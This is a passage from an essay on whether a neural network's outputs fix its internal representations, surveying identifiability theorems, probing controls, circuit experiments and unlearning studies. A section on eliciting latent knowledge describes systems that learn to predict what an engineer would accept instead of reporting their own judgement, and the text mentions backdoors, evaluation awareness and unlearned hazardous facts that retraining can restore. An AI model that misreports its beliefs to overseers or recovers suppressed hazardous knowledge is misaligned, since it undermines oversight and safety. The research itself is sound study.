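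The small networks show why. On the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), the sum ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² is 2 for network A, 3 for network B, and 5 for B after we insert Q. If noise changes B's second readout weight from 0 to ε, then εx₂ leaks into the output, which can't happen in A because its hidden layer doesn't contain x₂. Similarly, the digit networks with added nuisance neurons got worse faster as noise in the weights increased.

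Only one of the three advantages, the one involving noise in the weights, ties a hidden layer to the task. A narrow phenomenalist can't take it into account, because a network's response to that noise isn't part of its output profile.

These results show which networks are possible, but they give little evidence about which ones training will find. When Braun and colleagues trained the digit network as usual, from small random weights, its hidden layer reflected the digits. They needed a separate optimisation to produce the elephants. The elephants show that good outputs don't guarantee sensible representations, but they are no reason to expect a language model's representations to be mostly senseless.

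### When outputs fix the weights

Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, studied networks with any number of layers in which each unit takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the previous layer, adds a number called a threshold, and applies the S-shaped function tanh(x/2). He proved that, under certain conditions, the network's outputs for all possible inputs determine the number of layers, the number of units in each, and every weight and threshold, apart from two trivial changes: reordering the units within a hidden layer, and reversing the sign of every weight and threshold that involves a given hidden unit.

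Fefferman and Markel give a shorter account of the result in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*. They describe an unknown network in a black box. We can't look inside, but we can give it any input and observe the output. They say this is enough "in principle" to work out what is in the box.

This doesn't contradict the two-unit example, because network B is linear and also has a weight of zero, which Fefferman's conditions forbid. The conditions also require the thresholds in a layer to be nonzero and to differ in absolute value. The ratio of a unit's weights to any two units in the next layer must not be a fraction with a small denominator (up to 100 times the number of units in that next layer). Randomly chosen weights and thresholds would almost certainly meet all of these conditions. According to *Neural network identifiability for a family of sigmoidal nonlinearities* (2019),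 Fefferman arrived at the conditions by working out what his proof needed. He hoped that someone would find the minimal conditions, and *Affine symmetries and neural network identifiability* (2020) has since done so for tanh networks.

The proof first reduces the problem to a network with one input, t, and one output, then lets t be a complex number. The function tanh(t/2) becomes infinite at odd multiples of πi, so each unit in the first layer becomes infinite at a row of evenly spaced points, called poles. A unit with weight ω has poles spaced 2πi/ω apart, so the spacing determines the weight, apart from its sign. Each unit in the second layer has infinitely many poles crowding around each pole of the first layer, and the poles of the third layer crowd around those of the second. The output therefore contains clusters of points within clusters. The number of levels gives the number of layers,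 and the arrangement of the points at each level gives the units and their weights.

Two networks that both meet Fefferman's conditions and have the same output profile must therefore have the same hidden activations, up to order and sign. If one has a state that meets the realist's conditions for representing something, so does the other. Every fact about representation in such a network would then follow from its outputs. This doesn't prove the phenomenalist right, because a fact can be deduced from outputs without being a fact about outputs. The theorem also applies only to comparisons between tanh networks, so it doesn't cover Block's enormous table, which has no hidden units.

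For other types of network, how far the outputs determine the weights depends on the function each unit applies. Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's incoming weights and threshold and halving its outgoing weights changes no output, so the outputs never completely determine the weights. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) reports that in ReLU networks of certain shapes, for a substantial share of possible weights, though not all, the outputs determine everything except this kind of rescaling and the order of the units. *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (2026) reports recent proofs that the outputs determine the weights to the same extent in typical cases when the units apply polynomials of high enough degree.

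### The last layer of a language model

For language models there is a less ambitious theorem with a much shorter proof, by Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*. Let f(x) be the last vector that a model computes after reading the prompt x, and let g(y) be the vector that its final matrix assigns to the token y. The probability of y is

P(y | x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′))

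where the sum is over every token y′ in the vocabulary. If we divide the probability of one token, a, by the probability of another, b, the sums cancel. Taking logarithms gives

log [P(a | x) / P(b | x)] = (g(a) − g(b))·f(x)

Suppose a second model, with vectors f\* and g\*, gives every token the same probability after every prompt. Then the left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. If the vectors have M entries, choose M pairs of tokens and stack their differences g(a) − g(b) as the rows of a matrix L, and likewise L\* for the second model. Then L f(x) = L\* f\*(x). If both matrices are invertible,

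f(x) = L⁻¹L\* f\*(x)

The matrix L⁻¹L\* doesn't depend on the prompt, so a single linear map turns the second model's last vector into the first model's.

The proof relies on a diversity condition, roughly that the token vectors differ from one another in all M dimensions. This requires at least M + 1 tokens. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues note in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and vectors with at most thousands of dimensions.

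Suppose a linear probe with weights w detects Spanish in the first model's last vector, f(x). If A maps the second model's last vector to the first's, then w·f(x) = w·Af\*(x) = (Aᵀw)·f\*(x), so a probe with weights Aᵀw gives the same scores on the second model. Whether a linear probe can find Spanish in the last layer therefore depends only on the output profile. The output profile doesn't determine the angles between vectors, because A can be any invertible matrix, like the Q that Braun and colleagues insert.

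Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, argue that a probe's success shouldn't depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates. They therefore favor kinds of probe that still work when those coordinates change. Linear probes meet this requirement, but a probe limited to a few individual units doesn't, because it might find a concept in one model and miss it in another with the same outputs.

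Network B lacks diversity because its readout ignores one dimension, so values in that dimension can change without affecting any output. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2025) extend the theorem to models like this, and to pairs of models whose vectors have different lengths. They split each model's last vector into the part that affects the probabilities and the part that doesn't. If two models have the same output profile, a linear map relates the parts that affect the probabilities, but the other parts can differ in any way.

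Suppose a model reads a text without being asked anything about it, and a linear probe can calculate from the model's last vector how likely the model would be to answer "yes" or "no" to a question like "Is the text written in English?" Marconato and colleagues prove that every other model with the same output profile also has this property, as long as the property depends only on the part of the vector that affects the probabilities.

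This is the best result so far for the phenomenalist. The output profile determines whether an active state contains the answer, even though that state is present when nobody has asked about the language. But the result is less impressive than it sounds, for two reasons.

First, the theorem doesn't restrict how a model computes f(x). A lookup table could store one vector for every possible prompt and multiply the matching one by the final matrix. Its last vectors would be just as easy to probe for Spanish as the network's. If such a table doesn't represent anything, this kind of decodability isn't enough for representation.

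Second, the theorem covers only the last layer, where its result is nearly inevitable. The equation for log ratios shows that the exact probabilities of enough tokens after a prompt give L f(x), which is the last vector in other coordinates. The last layer is therefore the output profile in a different form. Two models with the same last vectors could still have quite different vectors at earlier layers. When Claude completed the sentence about the animal that spins webs, the researchers found "spider" in the intermediate layers, which the theorem does not cover.

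### Nearly the same outputs

No two separately trained language models have exactly the same output probabilities. Models with nearly the same probabilities may or may not have nearly the same last layer, up to a linear map, depending on how "nearly" is defined.

Researchers usually measure the difference between two models by the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, which is the average over prompts of

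Σ P(y | x) log [P(y | x) / P′(y | x)]

where the sum is over tokens and P and P′ are the two models' probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues prove that this can be as small as we like while no linear map comes close to matching the models' last vectors.

Two models can have nearly identical outputs even though their internal representations are arranged differently. Suppose one model's token vectors are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and the vector for each prompt lies near the spoke for its most likely next token. A second model has the same spokes in a different order, and each cluster of prompts has moved with its spoke. Every prompt keeps its most likely token, but its second and third most likely tokens may change because the neighbouring spokes are different. As the spokes in both models get longer, the probability of the top token approaches 1 and the probabilities of the others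 approach 0. The KL divergence between the models also approaches 0, because it gives hardly any weight to tokens with tiny probabilities. But lengthening the spokes doesn't move the prompt vectors, and for some orders of the spokes no linear map takes one model's arrangement to the other's.

For example, suppose that after some Spanish prompt both models give "gato" a probability of 99.9999%, but one gives most of the remaining probability to "perro" and the other gives it to "aardvark". Few users would notice the difference, but the models' last layers may be arranged quite differently.

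The construction is artificial, but Nielsen and colleagues found something like it in practice. They trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten categories. Some classifiers that performed about equally well had very different last layers, apparently for a reason similar to the one in the construction.

A follow-up paper, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2026), shows that a different measure, the logit distance, does give a guarantee. If the logit distance between two models is small enough, a linear map nearly matches their last layers. This distance compares the scores that the models compute just before turning them into probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion has a very different score from one with a probability of one in a million, so rare tokens still affect the measure.

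A small KL divergence also limits the logit distance if every token always has at least some minimum probability τ. In that case

(logit distance)² ≤ (4 (log τ)² / τ) × (KL divergence)

But if τ is one in ten billion, the factor in front is about 21 trillion, so we would learn nothing unless the KL divergence were extremely small.

This affects distillation, a common way of making smaller models in which developers train a "student" to reproduce a "teacher" model's output probabilities, usually by reducing the KL divergence. In experiments with images, Nielsen and colleagues found that students trained this way could match the teacher's predictions while losing concepts that a linear probe could find in the teacher. Students trained to match the teacher's scores kept more of these concepts.

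This is awkward for phenomenalists because their conditionals require only that the right answers be highly probable. The wheel models can agree on all of these conditionals and still have very different last layers. Only the exact probabilities, down to those of the least likely tokens, determine the last layer, and most of these probabilities have nothing to do with the model's answer.

### Training a system to say what it believes

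*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies whether training can guarantee that a system answers honestly, especially on questions whose answers its developers can't check.

Friedl and colleagues give an example in which developers train a system to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts as feedback. If the engineer is right about every piece of code in training, the system might learn either to give its own best guess or to predict what the engineer would say, and both policies would get full marks. Their outputs differ only later, when the system sees code with a bug too subtle for the engineer to notice. Friedl and colleagues call a system that predicts the engineer's verdict an "evaluation simulator".

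Two theorems link an engineer's mistakes to evaluation simulators. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that a system can learn to predict, then every system that performs optimally under all conditions will be an evaluation simulator. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method does not favor any of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others.

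The second result is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it doesn't show that training will produce a simulator, or even that this is likely. It follows fairly directly from the assumption of indifference, since a method that doesn't favour either of two systems can't guarantee the honest one. A method that favours simpler systems, or uses activations as well as answers, might not be indifferent. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods to provide feedback.

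The proof's other assumptions matter more for representation. It treats a system's beliefs as a causal model, which is a set of variables with probabilities and arrows showing which variables influence which. An honest answer is the value this model makes most likely. The proof also assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so that "the code is correct" means the same to both, and that the system is never wrong about what it observes. Because the proof starts with a system that has beliefs with definite contents and concerns whether the system will report them, it can't show that any actual network has beliefs it doesn't report.

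Friedl and colleagues try to remain neutral between theories on which beliefs are internal states and theories on which they are dispositions to behave, which is difficult. Suppose that believing some code is correct just means being disposed to say so when asked. Then a system that calls buggy code correct believes that it is correct, and is being honest. Someone who holds a dispositional theory and wants to call this system dishonest has to find evidence in its other outputs that it believes the code is buggy. For instance, the system might exploit the bug, or avoid using the code in its own programs.

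### Every question or only some

Friedl and colleagues' second result concerns the limits of a finite set of tests. The developers can't tell the honest system from the simulator because they haven't asked a question that the two would answer differently, just as a tester who tries only 2023 prompts misses the backdoor.

The two-unit networks are a small example of this. If we only test network B on inputs where x₂ is 0, we can't distinguish it from a network that outputs x₁ + x₂. Braun and colleagues point out that, in general, we can change a network's first layer of weights in any direction that the tested inputs don't contain without changing any output we have seen. The changed network may still give quite different outputs on other inputs.

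Under the right assumptions, finitely many questions can be enough to infer a network's internals. One prompt is enough to find a language model's last vector for that prompt, up to a linear map, if the developer reveals exact probabilities and we know which tokens to compare. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* mentions a result that, under further conditions, two ReLU networks that agree on only some of the possible inputs must have the same weights up to order and scale. *The Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (2026) shows that, in one case, the derivatives up to the seventh order at a single input determine every combination of an attention network's weights that affects its function. These derivatives measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. They are a finite amount of information, but a chatbot user can't get them, because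 there are no tiny changes between one token and the next.

Users also rarely see exact probabilities. Someone who sees only the text has to estimate them by asking the same question many times, and a token with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion attempts to appear once. Nielsen and colleagues rearranged the last layer by changing probabilities this small, so no realistic amount of conversation would reveal the difference.

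To infer an internal state from a realistic number of outputs, we therefore need an assumption about which networks training tends to produce. Some evidence suggests that training narrows the possibilities. Roeder and colleagues found that the last layers of separately trained models came closer to matching, up to a linear map, as the models and their training data grew. Nielsen and colleagues found in experiments with artificial data that wider networks had more similar last layers. We can't infer from either finding whether large networks that behave alike also compute their answers the same way at earlier layers.

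## Experiments on networks that behave alike but differ inside

In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked inside systems that behave alike, ranging from four noisy switches to a language model with 7.6 billion weights. They also worked out how much evidence it takes to establish a claim about what goes on inside.

### A loop and a chain

Their simplest example is a pair of systems in which every unit is either on or off. The first system is recurrent, meaning its signals run in loops. At every step, each of its four units takes input from the other three and comes on if an odd number of them are on, but it follows this rule only 78 to 85% of the time. The second system is a feed-forward chain, which has no loops. Its first unit takes no input, and each later unit copies the one before it correctly about 70% of the time.

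An experimenter sets unit 1 to on or off, waits two steps, and reads a single output, which is unit 1 again in the recurrent system and unit 3 in the chain. In the chain, the output is a copy of a copy of the input. In the recurrent system, the starting state of unit 1 reaches the output by three routes, and that of every other unit by two. Since the units respond only to whether the number of their inputs that are on is odd or even, two routes cancel out and three have the same effect as one. The output of the recurrent system is therefore also a noisy copy of the input.

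The two systems are also equally noisy. If a unit is right with probability p, its fidelity is defined as 2p − 1. When errors are independent, fidelities multiply. The product is 0.56 × 0.60 × 0.66 × 0.70, or about 0.155, for the four recurrent units, and 0.394 × 0.394, also about 0.155, for the two copying steps in the chain. In both systems, the output matches the input with probability (1 + 0.155)/2, or about 58%.

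He and colleagues compare the two systems' integrated information, which is roughly how much a system's parts constrain one another. It is 0.28 bits for the recurrent system and zero for the chain. A contested theory identifies this quantity with consciousness, but we can use the measure without accepting the theory. They also prove that, for any one delay the experimenter chooses, every recurrent network of this kind has a feed-forward twin with the same outputs at that delay. But the outputs of the two systems differ after one step or three, so a phenomenalist who counts outputs at every delay can tell them apart without looking inside.

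### Information distance

Suppose we want to establish a claim about a system θ, such as that its integrated information is above zero. Let H be the set of systems for which the claim is false. In each trial the experimenter takes some action a, such as setting certain units and recording others, and P_θ^a gives the probabilities of the possible outcomes. He and colleagues define the information distance as

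D\*(θ) = max_w inf_{θ′ ∈ H} Σ_a w_a KL(P_θ^a ‖ P_θ′^a)

where w_a is the share of trials spent on action a, and KL is the divergence that Nielsen and colleagues used to compare language models. The distance measures how much an average trial helps to separate θ from the system in H that is hardest to tell apart from it, if the experimenter divides her trials among the actions as well as possible.

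Suppose a test has at most a probability α of asserting the claim when the claim is false. If D\* is positive and the test is sure to assert the claim eventually when the claim is true, the test needs at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. If D\* is zero, the test has at most a probability α of asserting the claim even when the claim is true, however many trials we run.

If the experimenter can only set the input and read the output two steps later, the chain belongs to H and gives every outcome the same probability as the recurrent system does. Every KL term is zero, so D\* is zero, and the experimenter cannot distinguish the two systems with any number of trials. Recording a single internal unit makes them distinguishable, with odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

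A phenomenalist can accept this result. The theorem shows that certain outputs can't settle a claim about mechanism, but not that claims about representation are claims about mechanism.

### Thirty networks that compute parity

He and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks, each with six hidden units, to read six bits and report after each bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 were 100% accurate, although their exact output probabilities may have differed.

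To find where a network kept the running answer, the researchers gave it three bits, overwrote some of its hidden units with their values from a run on three other bits, and then gave it three more. Suppose the first three bits are 110, the other run's bits are 100, and the last three are 001. The right answer is "odd" for 110001 and "even" for 100001. If the network outputs "even", the overwritten units carried the information it needed from the other run. The researchers tried every set of units on all 512 combinations of bits and looked for the smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time. That set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

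Some of these differences may be small. In one network, the smallest set shrank from four units to three between two points in training because the best set of three crossed the 90% threshold.

The researchers ran a similar test on GPT-2 small and on five models with the same design and training recipe that differ only in their random seed, which affects the starting weights, among other things. The models had to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and all were at least 98.9% accurate. The researchers then took some of the attention heads, which are the parallel parts of each layer's attention step, and replaced their outputs with the ones they produced on a sentence that repeated Mary's name instead of John's. They checked whether the model now preferred "John".

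At the 90% cutoff, GPT-2 small needed three heads, while each of the five other models needed two. At 95%, three of the five needed two heads and two needed three. No two of the five used the same pair of heads at the 90% cutoff, but that means little because the order of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Four of them used one head in layer 8 and one in layer 10, and the fifth used one in layer 8 and one in layer 9. On this task, at least, models that differ only in their seed seem to do much the same thing in similar layers.

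These models also show what information distance means in practice. In one, the best pair of heads succeeded 97.5% of the time, and establishing that some pair beats 90% typically took 391 interventions. In another, the best pair succeeded 90.5% of the time, and establishing the same claim took about 73,000 interventions. The claim was true of both models, but the second was much closer to a model for which it is false.

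### From small networks to larger ones

The researchers then tested seven larger language models on up to three tasks each: the sentences about names, recalling the capitals of countries, and answering multiple-choice questions. Before the main experiment, they wrote down 223 claims of the form "at most k heads are enough at this cutoff" and predicted how many interventions each would need. They established 220 of the claims, and 89% of these needed a number of interventions within the predicted range. This is an impressive result, although the claims overlap, because if two heads are enough then so are three, and a set that meets a 95% cutoff also meets a 90% one.

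In six of the 16 combinations of model and task, they also established that no smaller set of heads was enough, so the exact number needed is known. To recall capitals, a model with 1.5 billion weights needed exactly two heads, while a smaller and a larger model from the same family needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

This kind of claim is weaker than a claim about content. The heads that the researchers swap in the sentence about Mary and John might carry the information that John is the repeated name, that Mary is getting the drink, or that the next word is "Mary". The swap would succeed in each case, because all three change together between the two sentences. It shows that the heads are a vehicle and play a causal role, but not what they stand for.

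Circuits of different sizes may also represent the same thing. A network that keeps the running answer in four units and one that keeps it in two may both represent whether the count is odd. A realist therefore needs more than a difference in circuit size to show that two networks with the same outputs represent different things.

### Two skulls

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) studies small networks that take a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and output a colour. Running such a network on every point of a grid produces a picture of all its outputs on that grid. Each hidden unit also has a value at every point, so these values can be drawn as a picture too.

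One of the networks draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a website where users looked at 15 pictures at a time and chose which to breed from. A program then made random changes to the networks that drew the chosen pictures. Nobody set out to make a skull. Kumar and colleagues gave a network with the same layout random weights and trained it with gradient descent, the usual method, to copy the skull, and the two pictures look identical.

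In the evolved network, the hidden units' pictures become symmetrical early on, and particular units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. In the trained network, the hidden units form an irregular patchwork, and the two sides don't match until the output.

The difference also appears when we vary a single weight. In the evolved network, changing one weight makes the mouth taller or shorter, changing another makes the skull wink, and most changes keep the picture symmetrical. In the trained network, changing a weight distorts the picture and almost always ruins the symmetry. Kumar and colleagues chose which examples to print, trying to show both networks at their best, but they published the full set of examples.

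This could happen if an early unit computes a bell-shaped function of the horizontal coordinate, which has the same value at matching points on the left and right. Anything later units compute from it is also symmetrical, so changing a later weight alters both sides together. If a network has separate machinery for each side, a change can affect one side without affecting the other. The evolved network is therefore like Evans's speaker who has one disposition for each word, and the trained network is more like the speaker who has one for each sentence.

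Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation "fractured", because it handles one regularity in several unconnected pieces, and "entangled", because parts that ought to be independent affect one another. They consider whether the trained network might be just as well organised in other coordinates, since an invertible matrix can make a tidy hidden layer look untidy. They think this is unlikely, because the network's hidden pictures contain fine patterns that have little to do with a skull. They also varied the weights in random directions instead of one at a time, and found the same contrast. The random-direction test is better evidence than the single-weight tests, which depend on the choice of coordinates.

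They say that the evolved network "knows" the skull is symmetrical, which seems too strong. The network draws only one picture, so none of its activations can distinguish a symmetrical picture from an asymmetrical one or carry the information that this one is symmetrical. The symmetry is built into the weights, and we can say that the network uses one mechanism for both sides without attributing a belief about skulls to it.

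Kumar and colleagues are more cautious about large models, where they argue partly by analogy and partly from odd mistakes. For example, GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. They say it may have learned a single method of adding, or it may just have covered more cases with separate methods. They conclude that large models' behaviour suggests fractured representations, not that anyone has shown them to be widespread. Behaviour is weak evidence here because, as the skull example shows, a network can be fractured without making any mistakes.

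### Facts that come back

Evans also compared his speakers by what they could learn, and further training provides a similar test for networks. Developers sometimes want a model to forget something, such as how to make a weapon, and train it until it stops giving the information. It may then answer like a model that never had the information. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) devised a test of whether the information is still in the model's weights.

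They collected facts that are hard to guess from one another, such as the years of various 20th-century events. They trained a model to unlearn all of the facts, retrained it on four fifths of them, and tested it on the rest. In most of their experiments, they used Llama 3, a model with 8 billion weights, and retrained it on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. They compared its accuracy with that of the original model after the same retraining. For facts learned in its original training, the model that had unlearned them recovered at least 88% of the original model's accuracy with each of the three unlearning methods.

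The test was multiple choice, so some correct answers were presumably guesses. The years of real events also may not be entirely independent of one another. As a control, Deeb and Roger taught a model random birth years for people with invented names, had it unlearn them, and retrained it on some of them. Unlearning seemed more robust for these facts. So the highest recovery rates come from facts whose independence is less certain.

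In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) used networks small enough that they could read the knowledge from the weights. Each network learned to recognise several clauses, such as "inputs 6, 10, 11 and 15 are all on". The researchers made it stop recognising one clause, then trained it only on the others. They counted the excluded clause as recovered if the network detected at least 80% of its instances within 60 passes through the data.

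They compared three ways of removing the clause. The first ran training in reverse on examples of it, and the clause came back in 46% of cases. The second trained a copy of the network to recognise the clause better, then subtracted the resulting change from the original weights, and the clause came back in 83% of cases. The third trained a new network only on the original's answers for the other clauses, and the clause never came back.

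The new network is a useful control because it never learned the clause. Its failure suggests that training on the other clauses doesn't teach this one. In the networks where the clause could return, removing the clause had hardly changed the direction of the weights that encoded it.

### Facts that return by themselves

Even ordinary training can hide facts without erasing them. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) taught a model facts about invented people, such as their home towns. They then trained it on new people whose answers all came from one half of the possible answers. The model soon stopped giving old answers from the other half. As it kept learning about the new people, many of the old answers came back, although it never saw them again.

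To explain this, they split the change in the model's scores for each old fact a into two parts:

z_a(t) − z_a(0) = c(t) + v_a(t)

Here z_a(t) is the list of scores for the possible answers after t steps of new training, c(t) is the average change over old facts of the same type, such as home towns, and v_a(t) is the part specific to fact a. Subtracting c(t) removed the sudden loss and left only a slow decline. New training had pushed all the old facts towards the new answers together, and this shared shift can't erase the differences between them.

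They found a similar effect in OLMo 2 1B, a language model trained on ordinary text. Old facts came back after training on invented people with random answers, but not after training on real products and their makers. In the second case, the researchers removed the single largest component of the change that training had made to each weight matrix, and most of the lost facts returned. Removing a random component of the same size did nothing. The edited model recalled more old facts than the unedited model had when it knew equally many new ones, so moving the weights back towards their original values did more than return the model to an earlier stage of the same training.

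### Something left or a head start

If we retrain a model on a fact it has lost, quick relearning is weak evidence that the fact was still stored in it. The fact may just be easy to learn, since the model has already learned a lot about dates and organisations. Deeb and Roger also point out that nobody has a reliable baseline for how long relearning should take.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses a network with random weights as a baseline for networks that learn a grammar with several levels of rules and then, through further training, stop using some of them. These networks took longer to relearn the lowest-level rules they had stopped using than the baseline network took to learn them, because they first had to undo the suppression. A network may therefore be slow to relearn a fact because training has suppressed it rather than erased it.

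The evidence is much better when the retraining data don't contain the lost fact. The answer then has to come from the weights, unless the model guesses it. Deeb and Roger make this precise with the founding of the World Health Organization in 1948. Let Y be the true answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has completely removed the information if and only if

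I(U(θ); Y) = 0

which means that the weights would have been no different, apart from chance, if the organization had been founded in 1949 and the training text had reflected that. Recovering such facts more often than by guessing shows that the weights still depend on them. This is the information a realist needs for a standing representation, as when a model's weights depend on what "hola" meant in its training data.

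Recovering the information through retraining doesn't show that the model could use it beforehand. The unlearned model might still compute "1948" in its middle layers and block it in later ones, or it might not compute it at all until retraining repairs the path. A modest realist, who takes a standing representation to be a capacity to form active ones, would say that the unlearned model represents the year only in the first case. In the second case, the model is like a disk that still holds a deleted file, which no program can open until someone repairs the directory.

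Palit and colleagues' results look more like the first case, since they recovered the old answers from a model's existing scores by subtraction, without retraining it. The evidence on deliberate unlearning is mixed. Deeb and Roger note that linear probes do badly after one common unlearning method, although the right prompts can still extract the information. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) also interprets forgetting as a loss of access, but warns that its evidence is indirect and doesn't show that anyone could recover the facts.

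### Outputs after retraining

A phenomenalist can reply that all of this evidence still consists of outputs. Deeb and Roger retrained a model and then asked it questions. If an unusual prompt can get a fact out of the unlearned model, she doesn't need to appeal to retraining, because the answer is already part of the model's output profile.

Even if no prompt would get the model to answer "1948", she can still say that it would give that answer if someone retrained it on other facts. Predictions about retraining also help her with refusal training, because a model that refuses to answer may differ from one that doesn't know the answer in what it would output after retraining on unrelated questions.

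But two networks with the same output profile now could have different profiles after the same retraining. If the phenomenalist counts this as a difference in what they represent now, she has moved from narrow to broad phenomenalism.

She also has to say which retraining counts, because the right data could teach almost any network to answer "1948" or "1949". The natural rule is to allow only data that give no clue to the answer. She can state this rule without the word "represents", but her reason for it is that the answer should come from the network rather than the new data. She is using the retrained network's outputs as evidence about something that was in the weights before the retraining.

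## Reading out concepts the network was not asked about

Unlike retraining, probing does not change the network being studied. While a model continues a Spanish passage, researchers can apply a probe to its activations to classify the language without asking the model about it.

### Training and testing a probe

The linear probe in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) is typical. It first subtracts the average activations of the training examples, which leaves a list h̃ for each example. It then computes

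p = σ(w·h̃), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1, which we can read as the probability that the concept is present.

Suppose a layer had only two activations. Two Spanish passages produce (4, 1) and (4, 3), and two English ones produce (2, 1) and (2, 3). The average is (3, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1) and (1, 1) for Spanish, and (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) for English. The weights w start at (0, 0), so at first the probe gives every passage a probability of 0.5. A training step then moves w by the sum of (y − p)h̃ over the passages, where y is 1 for Spanish and 0 for English:

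0.5(1, −1) + 0.5(1, 1) − 0.5(−1, −1) − 0.5(−1, 1) = (2, 0)

With w at (2, 0), the probe gives the Spanish passages a 0.88 probability of being Spanish and the English ones 0.12. To test it, we need a passage it hasn't seen. If a new Spanish passage produces (3.5, 1), subtracting the average gives (0.5, −1). The score is then 1 and the probability 0.73, so the probe correctly classifies the passage as Spanish.

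Real probes have many more weights. Poulis and colleagues probed a version of Llama 3.1 with 4,096 activations per token at each layer, to predict whether statements like "The city of Paris is in France" are true. They trained the probe on 1,116 statements and tested it on 478 others. Only the test results count, because a probe with so many weights could fit any training labels. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that scores every false statement above every true one gets 0.

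### What a good score leaves open

A good test score shows only that the concept is decodable, as x₂ was from a two-unit network that ignored it.

The probe may also compute the answer itself. In the story about 17 crates of 24 bottles, a large enough probe, trained on many such stories, could read both numbers from the activations and multiply them, even if the model never computed the total. Goldstein and Levinstein raise the same worry about board games, where a probe could recover the list of moves and learn the rules itself.

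John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in 2019, which they called a control task. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) applies it to recent language models. The researchers give each word form a random category, which it keeps wherever it appears, and train an identical probe on these labels. The categories mean nothing, so the probe can learn them only by memorising words. The measure is

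selectivity = accuracy on the real labels − accuracy on the random labels

If a probe scored 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones, its selectivity would be only 5 points, and we should suspect that it had memorised most of its answers.

Low selectivity can be hard to interpret, though. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) follows two language models through training. For two measures of sentence structure, selectivity was negative throughout, so the random labels were easier to predict than the real ones. But selectivity rose steadily, which suggests the models were learning something about sentence structure.

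Another check is to probe a network with random weights. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) cites work from 2018 and 2019 in which probes of such networks were quite accurate. Random weights scramble the input but usually don't destroy the information in it, so a probe can learn to unscramble it. If a probe for Spanish scored 95% on an untrained network and 97% on the trained one, training would account for little of the probe's accuracy.

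Some recent controls are too easy to pass. *Knowing Before Answering* (2026) shuffles the labels in a three-way task, and average accuracy across 13 models falls to 33%, which is chance. But any probe will score about that on new examples if the labels are random, whatever the activations contain. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares random directions in activation space with a probe trained to separate tests from ordinary conversations. The random directions do no better than guessing, so the trained probe has clearly found some difference between the two. But that difference may be one of style, because the tests and the conversations came from different datasets.

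A control is better when it tests a particular rival explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which internal states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe might detect only how early a state comes. To test this, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 of the main probes did better than these.

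### What the text already gives away

Garg proposes comparing every probe with a floor and a ceiling. The floor is how well one can predict the concept from some simple description of the input, such as counts of short letter sequences. The ceiling is how well one could predict it from the whole input. The result is the share of the gap that the probe covers:

(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

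He applied this to a well-known claim that the language model Llama 2 represents where places are. For places around the world, letter sequences in their names explain 61% of the variation in their coordinates. The published probes explain 63 to 77% of the remaining variation, so the model seems to add a good deal of information. Within New York City, letter sequences explain 33% of the variation, while the published probes explain 22% for a small version of the model and 36% for a large one, so neither clearly improves on the letter sequences.

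Another set of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and social class from a chatbot's activations with 94 to 98% accuracy. A classifier given only the text scored 92 to 98%. Garg points out that the conversations were role-played and written to reveal these attributes, so we can't tell from the scores whether the model represents them.

The Spanish passage has the same problem. A program that counts letter sequences can recognise Spanish almost perfectly, so a probe can hardly do better. Truth is a more interesting case, because a sentence's wording often doesn't show whether it is true.

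### The search for a truth direction

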